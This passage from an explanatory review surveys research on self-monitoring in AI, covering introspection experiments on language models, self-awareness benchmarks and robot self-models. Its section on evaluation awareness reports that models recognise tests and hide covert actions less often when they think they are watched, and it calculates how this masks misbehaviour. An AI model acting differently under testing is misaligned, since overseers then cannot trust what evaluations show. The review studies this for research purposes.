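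The study used four kinds of game. In the logic game, players could work out which figure they controlled by reasoning from what happened after a key press. In the contingency game, they had to notice which figure moved in response to their key presses. The third game reassigned the keys, so that a key that had moved the figure up might now move it left, and the fourth transferred control to a different figure.

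People were nearly optimal at this, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms fell far short, although they can master much more complicated video games. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that finding oneself quickly helps people cope with unfamiliar settings.

An invented game with four figures shows why changing the controls is a good test. The player controls one figure, and each of the other three moves up, down, left or right at random at every step. If the player knows that a key means "up", one press rules out each of the other figures with a probability of 3/4, leaving fewer than one of them on average. If the keys may have changed, the first press rules out none, because any movement could be the key's new effect. A second press of the same key rules out each figure that doesn't repeat its first movement, which again has a probability of 3/4 for each of the other three.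 A player who allows for changed keys therefore needs one extra press, while a player who still assumes that a changed key means "up" rules out its own figure at once.

A transfer of control causes a different problem. Suppose the player counts how often each figure has moved as commanded, as the ring program did. After 20 steps, its own figure has 20 matches and a stranger has about five. If control then passes to that stranger, the stranger gains one match per step while the old figure gains an average of 0.25, so the lead of 15 takes another 20 steps to disappear. The player therefore takes as long to stop identifying the old figure as its own as it spent controlling it. Counting only the last few steps would fix this.

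These calculations show how researchers can use the games to distinguish a habit from an ability to search for oneself. An algorithm that learns good moves for familiar screens may score well until the keys change, without representing which figure is its own. The calculations don't show that this is why the algorithms in the study did badly. The comparison also favours people because they start a new game expecting to control something on the screen, while an algorithm that starts from random weights has to learn that it controls anything.

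Language models can pick up this expectation from text. *Reason to Play* (2026) includes one run in which DeepSeek V3.2 played a game called ZELDA from a prompt that listed the possible actions but none of the rules. The model's first stretch of reasoning, over 12,000 characters long, was mostly about which of the listed objects it controlled, if any. It considered the green object and then the dark blue one, and worked out which moves each would allow. By about the twentieth step, it was carrying out a plan with hardly any written reasoning. This is a single run, and long reasoning before the first move is weak evidence of how many moves the model needs to find the object it controls. Running the model on the games with reassigned keys and changing figures would allow a direct comparison with the 124 people.

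## Language models in artificial tests

Language models pose two difficulties that small agents trained from scratch do not. A language model can describe itself by imitating what people have written, without examining itself. It may also recognize that it is in a test and behave differently.

Researchers use two main designs to separate self-knowledge from imitation. One is to ask a model for facts about itself that no text contains, and check whether its answers are more accurate than an outsider's. The other is to change the model's internal state and test whether it can detect the change.

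### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. Each model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its prediction with its actual response.

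Models did this badly at first, scoring about as well as if they had always named the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. An outsider could have learned general patterns from the same examples, so the researchers also trained other models on them:

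| Model whose answers were to be predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

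Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount" may internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It also fits another experiment, in which the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The altered model's predictions matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%, although the researchers had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

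Simulation gives a model information that an outsider lacks, but it requires very little self-knowledge. To predict the second letter of the word it would write after "Mount", a model can work out the word and then find the letter, and both steps are about a mountain rather than the model. The model's advantage disappeared when the question was about a tendency. Llama predicted whether it would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5%. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a similar split in four families of models, where training improved the models' predictions of single answers but did not change their knowledge of how they generally behave.

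### A near-twin as the outsider

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that this resemblance could give a model an advantage without any introspection. They tested 21 open models without training them further, including some that differed only in their random seed.

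Take the sentences "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers can measure a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gives to the two strings:

Δ = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

Researchers can test a language model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, or by asking it which sentence is better English. If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than a very similar model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. One model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this pattern predicted. Most models judged grammar accurately by both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of about 0.25,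 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

This is strong evidence against treating a model's grammatical judgements as reports of its internal probabilities. It is weaker evidence about introspection in general, because the model is asked about good English, not about itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a more direct test. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Another model makes the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. If the second model does equally well, the first may have inferred its temperature by reading what it wrote.

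### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study first released in 2025, avoided the need for a comparison model by creating the internal state to be reported. To plant "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it responded to "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a list of numbers, *v*, that represents the concept. Lindsey then added this list to the activations *h* at one layer of the network, with a strength α:

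*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. To succeed, the model has to say that it detects a thought before it mentions the concept, name the concept correctly, and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which makes a false-alarm rate above 3% unlikely.

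The design controls well for imitation of training text. A model's training data may include many accounts of intrusive thoughts, but it can't show whether a researcher has just added "bread" to the model's activations. The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so a difference in the model's first words must come from its activations. This reasoning doesn't extend to the rest of the answer, where Claude described injected thoughts as intense or unnatural. Lindsey warns that these details may be invented.

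Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model say yes, and found that they didn't raise the number of affirmative answers to unrelated questions. The model also didn't seem to report injections just to get a chance to talk about the concept, because it still detected 18% of them when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked after a "no". But detection depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed anything specific.

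Lindsey also tested a more natural use of self-monitoring. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added "bread" to the activations from just before that word, the model said it had meant to say it. Both conversations contained the same text, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. The signalling agents that received an echo of their messages faced a similar problem, though they had to learn to solve it through reward.

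### Replications, and a great many apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. These are the rates at each model's best layer, leaving out incoherent responses:

| Model | Detected an injection | Detected it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
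| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

With only 30 control trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5% even with no false alarms among them. Qwen's detection rate of 53.9% is far above that, but its 3.6% at the weakest layer is not evidence of detection.

The models were much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Partial access to the concept should have produced wrong guesses with related meanings, so Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects only that something is unusual. Its correct answers may come from the injection itself, since adding "bread" to the activations makes the word "bread" more likely. In another experiment, putting the injected word into the model's earlier reply raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage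 points and detection by at most 11.4.

Their controls are less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen was as willing to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, an injection led it to claim in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the real question more often than to either of these, so it still detected some injections, but part of the hit rate at that layer probably comes from a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

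Small models tend to say yes more than large ones do. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore replaces the original question with two tasks in which a general tendency to agree doesn't help. Across six models, those with at least about two to three billion parameters reliably scored above chance, while those with one billion scored at or below chance.

### Where the ability comes from

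*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. It was presumably continuing the conversation in a way it had learned from human writing. A researcher who ran only the injection trials would have reported a hit rate of about 40%, twice that of Claude Opus 4.1, for a model that could not distinguish the two kinds of trial.

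Post-training removed the false alarms. OLMo 3.1 32B's developers released a copy of the model from each training stage, and the stage that helped was training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After the ordinary training on example answers, the model's hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate. After training on the pairs, it was 9.8 points above. When the researchers trained the model themselves with the responses in each pair in random order, the two rates differed by only 0.6 points, so the contrast between better and worse responses seems to matter.

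The same training can also hide detection. Developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or feelings, so a confident denial may be as much a product of training as a confident claim. When the researchers weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a related gap in other open models, which deny that anything has happened after an injection even though their output probabilities shift. The hit rate therefore depends on both a model's ability to detect an injection and its tendency to report one, so a low rate doesn't show that the ability is missing.

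The detection mechanism has two stages. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions, and these suppress later features that normally make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of noticing from naming.

### An alarm that doesn't know its cause

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. It must also come from a representation *of* those states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size would meet the first condition and fail the second. Like the program that counts matches on the ring, it would be accurate without containing anything that deserves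 a name like "self-awareness".

One group of studies fails the first condition. In these, researchers sort sentences into two classes according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' words as they were before the network processed them in context, and these classifiers did at least as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models scored only slightly better than they would have by always choosing the more common label. In the original tests, the models could have succeeded by noticing, for instance, that one class contained the immoral actions.

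Injected thoughts meet the first condition by design, so Singh and colleagues tested what the models detect. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had distinguished injections from normal trials, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models still failed to distinguish the cases when the prompt offered "manipulated text" as a possible answer. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

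These results refute the claim that the two models recognise interventions on their activations as such, but not the weaker claim that an internal disturbance can set off an alarm. The text in an injection trial contains nothing odd, so the alarm must be a response to the model's processing. This is a crude form of self-monitoring in the functional sense, like noticing that one feels ill without knowing why. Singh and colleagues point out that a genuine monitor might not be able to identify where a state came from. They also couldn't test Lindsey's models, because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations.

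It is still unclear whether the alarm serves any purpose outside these experiments, but *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that it might. In models trained to report signals that arise in their own processing, the parts that detect anomalies also produced those reports. The study doesn't settle whether models without such training have any special access to themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on that question mixed, which seems right for the models tested so far.

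### What AwarenessBench measures

Planting a thought requires access to a model's activations. Question-and-answer tests don't, which makes them easier to run and more exposed to imitation. *AwarenessBench* contains 14,381 items on 15 abilities. Besides the questions about what an AI can do, which a model could answer from general knowledge, several abilities concern the model itself. Most of them have a shortcut:

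| Ability | Task | How to score well without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | Answer a hard question, then say whether one knows how to solve it | Fail most questions and always say no |
| Meta-evaluation | Answer and state a confidence from 0 to 100% | Always state one's average accuracy |
| Meta-monitoring | Solve a problem and list the conditions one used | List the conditions that the problem requires |
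| Self-image | Answer a personal question the same way ten times | Always say "vanilla" |
| Self-recognition | Pick the passage one is likelier to have written | Recognise the style of AI writing |
| Stage judgement | Say, for example, whether a text comes from a test | Recognise a familiar test format |

The scoring rules allow shortcuts. In the knowledge boundary test, a model gets credit for saying it knows when its answer is right, or that it doesn't know when its answer is wrong. A model that answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and always says it doesn't know scores 80%. Meta-evaluation groups answers by similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its average accuracy. A model that always states its average accuracy gets full marks, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (a type-2 AUROC of 0.5). The self-image score adds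 up the squares of each answer's share, so answering a question about ice cream with "vanilla" eight times and "chocolate" twice gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model has never eaten ice cream, so a high score on this question means that it imitates a person consistently.

The total scores of 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. On a smaller set of questions, engineers averaged 66.7, doctoral students 65.8 and high-school pupils 62.7. The paper concludes that most models lag behind people in self-awareness, where the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 50.6%. But this comparison covered only two of the four self-awareness abilities, and the human score for one of them, self-recognition, was fixed at 100% after a pilot test. That fixed score may account for a large part of the gap.

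According to the paper, the median model outscored people on only one ability, stage judgement. If this finding holds, the aspect of their situation that models are best at identifying is whether they are taking a test. But the paper also reports that the median model scored 26.9% higher than the best human group on social awareness as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the finding.

### How often models recognise a test

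In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test material and real conversations and asked which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The human comparison group reached 0.92.

A model can also raise the possibility that it is being tested without being asked. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. These percentages and Needham's AUROC measure different things. A model may be able to identify tests when asked but seldom do so unprompted, or it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

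Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all documented test recognition in their own models. As *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out, their reports use different metrics. Some measure what a model represents internally, and others measure what it says or does. Readers therefore cannot rank the laboratories' models by comparing the published percentages.

Measurements of how well models recognise tests can mislead even when studies share a method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that measures both how well a model recognises tests and how easy a given test is to recognise. It found that the choice of model used to write the replies in the "real" conversations accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change the ranking of the models. A model that seems good at recognising tests may partly be recognising another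 model's style. Results also depend on the wording of the question, because a prompt that works very well for one model can leave others near chance.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters most if it changes how the model behaves, and Apollo and OpenAI found causal evidence that it does. The models they tested took fewer covert actions, such as hiding what they had done, when they believed they were in a test, and more when they believed they weren't.

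An invented example shows how this distorts a measurement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it recognises a share *r* of tests, the tester will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

1% × *r* + 10% × (1 − *r*)

This is 9.8% with *r* at 2%, 8.1% with *r* at 20.6%, and 2.8% with *r* at 80%. The model seems to improve as it gets better at recognising tests, though its conduct in real use may be just as bad as before.

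A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, separates detecting a test from acting on that detection. It also examines whether apparent recognition is only a reaction to format, such as a list of options marked A to D. The paper argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which of these a study measured.

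The distinction also determines when test recognition is a form of self-awareness. A simple classifier could sort texts into exams and ordinary conversations without self-awareness. A model that concludes "I am being tested now" has learned something about its own situation, and if it acts on that conclusion, it has used information about itself. This fits the functional definition of self-awareness better than answering many of the questions in *AwarenessBench* does.

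The same ability makes other kinds of self-awareness harder to measure. A model that recognises a question about its inner life as a test may give the answer its developers rewarded, whether or not that answer is true. A model may also have read about the test. The whisky-and-gold gridworld has been public since 2017, so a language model that avoids the flask could be recalling a paper. An agent trained only on its own board may learn habits that suit the board, but it can't recall a paper and has no concept of an outside world where people watch and score it.

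### More realistic tests or readings from inside

One way to keep models from recognising tests is to make the tests look more like real use. A tool such as EvalDetectBench can show which tests are easiest to recognise. But this approach suits simplified environments poorly, because a ten-by-ten board will never resemble a customer's request, and adding realistic files, people and interruptions brings back the confounding factors that the small world was meant to exclude. Testers also can't conclude that the approach has worked because a model doesn't mention being tested, since it may recognise the test and not say so.

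The other remedy is to look in the model's activations for recognition of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple probe separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The activations therefore differ, but the probe may not be accurate enough to classify a single conversation. If its readings for tests and real prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 10% of real prompts will catch only about 30% of tests. The probe may also respond to the format or subject of the prompts, and, as with the NetHack agents, the model may not use the information that the probe reads.

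Realism seems essential for safety tests, which ask how a model will act in real use, and internal readings are best used to check whether the model took the test as real. Tests of self-awareness in simplified environments have a better option: they can be designed so that the result is still valid if the model recognises the test. Lindsey's prompt tells the model that it is in an experiment. Neither knowing this nor having read the paper helps the model on a given trial, because only its activations reveal whether the researcher has planted anything. A mirror test can work the same way if the experimenter picks the robot's colour at random and shows it only in the reflection, so that a model that recognises the test still has to find out the colour.

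## Testing whether results carry over to real systems

Even when a test stays valid for a model that recognises it, the result describes only the system tested. A finding transfers if it also holds in another setting. Gridworld agents differ from deployed language models and working robots in several ways that could prevent transfer, and researchers know much more about some of these differences than others.

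### Five gaps

Richer environments offer more ways to fail and more shortcuts to success, but there is little evidence on how this affects self-monitoring. Xie did not try the wired-in modules in two dimensions, and the lower scores in the cluttered mirror room are hard to interpret because the instructions changed along with the clutter. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao outline a research agenda in which worlds like theirs could expand from gridworlds to simulated physics and real-world interaction, from two agents to large mixed populations, and from fixed partners to changing alliances. They did not test these extensions. They also warn that human assumptions can enter richer worlds unnoticed, which makes it harder to attribute a self-model to the task alone.

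A larger network can change a result in either direction. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in which Lederman and Mahowald planted thoughts, has about ten million times as many weights as Xie's largest agent. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, the smallest models failed where larger ones succeeded, so a failure in a small network doesn't show that a large one would fail. A large network may also learn without a self-signal what a small one could learn only with one.

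The same network can also have or lack a self-monitoring ability depending on how its developers trained it. OLMo, for example, could distinguish planted thoughts from ordinary trials only after training on paired responses.

A physical body adds friction, delays, wear and unreliable sensors. Experiments with robots provide better evidence on this gap than there is on any of the others, but nearly all of it concerns models of the body.

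Finally, a measure may mean something different in the new system. Phua's complexity score was lowest in the agent with a shared workspace, although its use in patients would suggest a high score there. The rubber hand illusion is another example. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and a person's hidden hand at the same time. The person comes to feel that the rubber hand is their own, and judges their hidden hand to be closer to the rubber hand than it is. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) describes a robot that makes a similar error.

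The robot's error can come from combining two sources of information. Suppose its joint sensors place the hand at 0 cm with a typical error of 2 cm, and its camera places it at 10 cm with a typical error of 4 cm. Such readings are usually weighted by one over their squared error, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/16 and the combined estimate is 2 cm. The estimate has drifted towards the rubber hand, but nothing in the calculation corresponds to a feeling of ownership. Butz and colleagues add that vision is usually the more precise sense in people, while robots tend to have more precise joint sensors, so equal drifts may have different causes.

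Testing a finding from a gridworld agent directly on a deployed language model crosses four gaps at once, all except the physical one. If the finding had an independent 80% chance of holding across each gap, it would hold across all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it did not hold, researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described an early success with real hardware. Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no information about how its parts fitted together. After each movement, a program generated 15 candidate bodies, each a small physics simulation meant to reproduce the tilt readings so far. It then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. After 16 movements, the program used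 the best candidate to develop a way of walking.

The researchers compared this method with two that chose movements at random, running each 30 times before and 30 times after shortening one leg:

| Choice of movements | Runs that found the right structure | Average error in length of damaged leg |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with all modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 5.60 cm |
| Random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 4.55 cm |
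| Chosen where the candidates disagreed most | 13 of 30 | 2.17 cm |

The advantage in finding the structure could be luck, since a gap as large as 13 of 30 against 15 of 60 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The advantage in measuring the damaged leg, which was 9.7 cm long, is much clearer. The researchers also used the best self-model to develop 30 gaits, then ran them on the robot. Unlike random movements, these gaits consistently moved it forward, but the distances differed from the predictions. After the damage, an updated self-model produced a new gait that kept the robot moving.

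*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) criticises such methods for needing many physical tests and a lot of computing time. It cites preliminary work on a humanoid robot in which identifying just eight parameters seemed to require thousands of tests. It also suggests that self-models fail to match the real robot because they leave out slipping, friction and fast movements.

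Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced the explicit simulations with a neural network in 2019. Evarts (2019) reports in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* that their robot arm recorded about 1,000 random movements, and that after less than 35 hours of training its self-model matched the arm to within about 4 cm. The arm picked up objects and dropped them in a container every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone. The 44% figure is the better measure of the self-model, because corrections can make up for the model's errors. The researchers then fitted the arm with a deformed part. The arm detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed its tasks with little loss of performance.

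Later self-models represent the whole body. The Creative Machines Lab, which Lipson directs, reports that its 2022 version is accurate to about one percent of the robot's workspace. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) explains how such a model can identify the type of damage. The program searches for the joint angles that best match the body in the camera images, then compares them with the commanded angles. For example, if a motor should be at 60 degrees but the best match is 30, it has probably jammed.

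That system needed five depth cameras, but Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version 2025). Their network takes a point in space and the arm's joint angles, and estimates whether the arm fills that point and whether the camera can see it there. Combining these estimates along each line of sight produces a predicted silhouette, which is compared with the real one during training. The network was trained and validated on 10,000 images and tested on 2,000 others. Its predictions had lower errors than a randomly chosen training image or the image from the most similar known pose.

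Hu and colleagues obtained similar body shapes from simulated and real images and took this as a sign of robustness. But the real-world results used real images, so they show that the method works in both settings, not whether a self-model learned in simulation would work on the real arm. Error was also harder to measure on the real arm. The researchers knew the simulated arm's exact shape, but for the real one they had to compare silhouettes and use the engineering drawings as a reference. When they replaced a link with a bent one, the predicted and real silhouettes no longer matched. They retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images to see how recovery depended on the amount of data.

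### From a simulated robot to a real one

In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) transferred a self-model from simulation to a physical robot. The robot has four legs, twelve motors and a camera that faces the ground. The self-model, a neural network, uses five consecutive images and a proposed set of motor commands to predict how the robot's position and orientation will change. About five times a second, the robot compares 100 sets of commands this way and carries out the set with the best predicted result.

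The network learned from 400,000 simulated steps. To prepare it for the real world, the researchers weighed the robot's components, matched the timing of simulated and real movements, and varied the friction, lighting, floor patterns and motor noise during training. In simulation, the network's average error for walking forward on a rug pattern was 0.0019, compared with 0.0031 for a model that received only the motor commands. The real robot then walked forward and backward and turned both ways without further training. The network outscored the comparison methods on the rug and on a checkerboard floor absent from its training, though each method had only three trials.

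To test recovery from damage, the researchers fitted the robot with a hind leg that was missing half of its lower part. The robot veered to the right, and its movements no longer matched its predictions. It then moved at random for about 30 minutes and collected 7,000 steps of new data, less than 2% of the number it had needed in simulation. After retraining, it walked forward again.

During this retraining, a second network supplied the "correct" answers by estimating from the images how the robot had moved. That network had also learned in simulation, with an undamaged robot. If it misjudged the damaged robot's movements, the self-model would have learned the same mistakes and its error would still have fallen. The robot's restored ability to walk is therefore better evidence of recovery than the lower error.

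Predicting its own movements accurately also doesn't guarantee that a robot will move well. In a simulated test with the humanoid robot Atlas, the self-model's error for left turns was about 800 times smaller than that of a model without images, but with the self-model the robot travelled only 9% farther in the intended direction (1.67 against 1.53). A transfer study should therefore measure behaviour as well as the self-model's accuracy.

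Other laboratories have used the same approach on very different bodies. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a soft robotic hand that has no sensors and relies on a single camera watching it move. A damaged robot can also adjust how it moves directly, without modelling its body, and this is sometimes the better response. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that self-modelling needs a lot of data but can cope with very large changes, while direct adjustment often assumes that the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulated one.

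### Why a body is easier to model than one's own thinking

Success with body models shows that a system can learn about itself in simulation and use what it has learned on a physical machine. It doesn't show whether a system's ability to monitor its own processing would also transfer. According to Columbia Engineering, Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" and said his robot's self-awareness was "trivial compared to that of humans". In 2019, Evarts described modelling a robot's own mind as a further question that the researchers were starting to explore.

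Researchers can check a robot's model of its body against camera images of its arm. They have no such outside standard for a language model's report of an internal state unless the experimenter planted that state, as Lindsey did.

A body also stays much the same while the robot learns about it. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason to model the body separately from the task, just as a tennis player who takes up badminton doesn't have to learn to run again. By contrast, the network that controls a robot changes with every round of training, so a model of that network goes out of date. Unlike a body, the network can also change in ways that make it easier to model. Premakumar and colleagues' networks became simpler when they had to predict their own activations.

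Body models usually give the controller information it lacks, such as where a movement will take the hand, but Xie's modules mostly repeated what the agent's networks already represented. Engineers also know from mechanics which properties a simulated body must share with the real one, such as mass, friction and timing. They have no equally good theory of which properties of a small network must be preserved for its self-monitoring to work in a language model.

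Butz and colleagues make a related distinction between two processes in robots. One compares predicted sensations with actual ones. The other monitors how well the predictions have been matching and how uncertain the competing explanations are. The legged robot's damage alarm is an example of the first. The 2006 robot had something closer to the second, because it measured how much its 15 self-models disagreed and chose its movements accordingly. Across 30 runs, greater disagreement correlated with larger errors (rank correlation 0.425), so it gave a rough indication of how inaccurate the robot's self-models were. But engineers had built those models to be compared, and a single neural network has no ready-made set of competing models to compare.

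### A small-network finding that reached large models

Research on induction heads shows how a finding can become credible for large language models. An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information from earlier words to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains the invented words "wug dax" and later "wug" again. A head in an earlier layer marks "dax" as following "wug". At the second "wug", the induction head uses that mark to find "dax" and makes it a more likely continuation.

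In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out this mechanism in models with only two layers of attention heads. The mechanism normally needs two layers because one head has to prepare the information that the other uses. The researchers could therefore predict that one-layer models should lack induction heads and that deeper models should be able to develop them.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied the mechanism in 34 models in 2022, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by testing the models on repeated sequences of random words. The results are comparable across model sizes because a model can't have memorised a random sequence. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, during a short period when the model also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

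That coincidence didn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers changed the models' design to let one layer do what had required two. One-layer models then showed the improvement as well. In small models, the researchers also switched off individual heads and found that induction heads accounted for much of the ability. For the largest models, they acknowledged that they had only correlations.

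Later work has supported part of the claim. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova reported in 2024 that switching off a small share of the heads in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters brought performance on abstract pattern tasks close to chance. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that represent the task a set of examples has in common. The second type mattered more for learning from examples, especially in larger models, although many of these heads had started out as induction heads during training. The mechanism therefore carried over to large models, but it mattered less there than small models had suggested.

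This research was also easier to extend to larger models than research on self-monitoring would have been. All the models learned to predict text and had broadly similar designs, so they differed mainly in size. Research on self-monitoring has no comparable series of models. Phua, Xie, and Wu and Xiao studied only small agents, while Lindsey, and Lederman and Mahowald, started with large models. None of them followed one self-monitoring mechanism from a toy agent into a large model. Researchers have tested attention schemas in ball games, then in teams of agents and then in image classifiers, but they changed the task, the design and the measure along the way.

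### What a transfer study would need

A transfer study could start with a task that has the same structure in a simplified environment and in ordinary use. Suppose an agent must say which of two cues it saw. It gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. It can also take a second look, which loses it 0.2 points but makes it right 95% of the time. If its chance of being right after the first look is *p*, answering immediately earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, and looking again earns 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.7. It should therefore look again whenever *p* is below 0.85. A language model faces a similar choice when it can answer a question immediately or search for more information first.

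Butz and colleagues propose a robot test with a similar structure. A robot sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer over one of the three. If it can't tell which arm is its own, it should raise a finger and see which arm moves before deciding whether to pull back. This would test whether uncertainty about itself leads the robot to gather information.

The environment should become richer in stages, and each stage should change only one thing:

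| Stage | Environment | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small board | Small | Reward |
| 2 | Large board with distractions | Small | Reward |
| 3 | Large board with distractions | Large | Reward |
| 4 | Large board with distractions | Large | Text prediction, then reward |
| 5 | Everyday questions with an optional search | Large | Text prediction, then reward |

If the boards are represented as rows of symbols at every stage, the same type of network can be used throughout. A mechanism's disappearance then suggests that the training method is the cause if it happens at stage 4, or the environment if it happens at stage 5.

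Researchers should write down their prediction before the first stage. For example, they might predict that lowering the agent's internal confidence signal will raise the rate of second looks by at least ten percentage points and change its first answers by no more than two. Without a written prediction, they can too easily count a chance result as a success. With five independent measures at each of five stages and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one spurious success is 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵).

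Every stage also needs matched controls. One control agent should be the same size but have no confidence signal, and another should receive the signal from a different trial, as some of Wu and Xiao's agents received an echo from another episode. A separate predictor should forecast the agent's second looks from the cue alone. Any agent has good reason to look again at a blurred picture, so if this predictor does as well as the agent's own signal, the agent may be judging the picture rather than itself.

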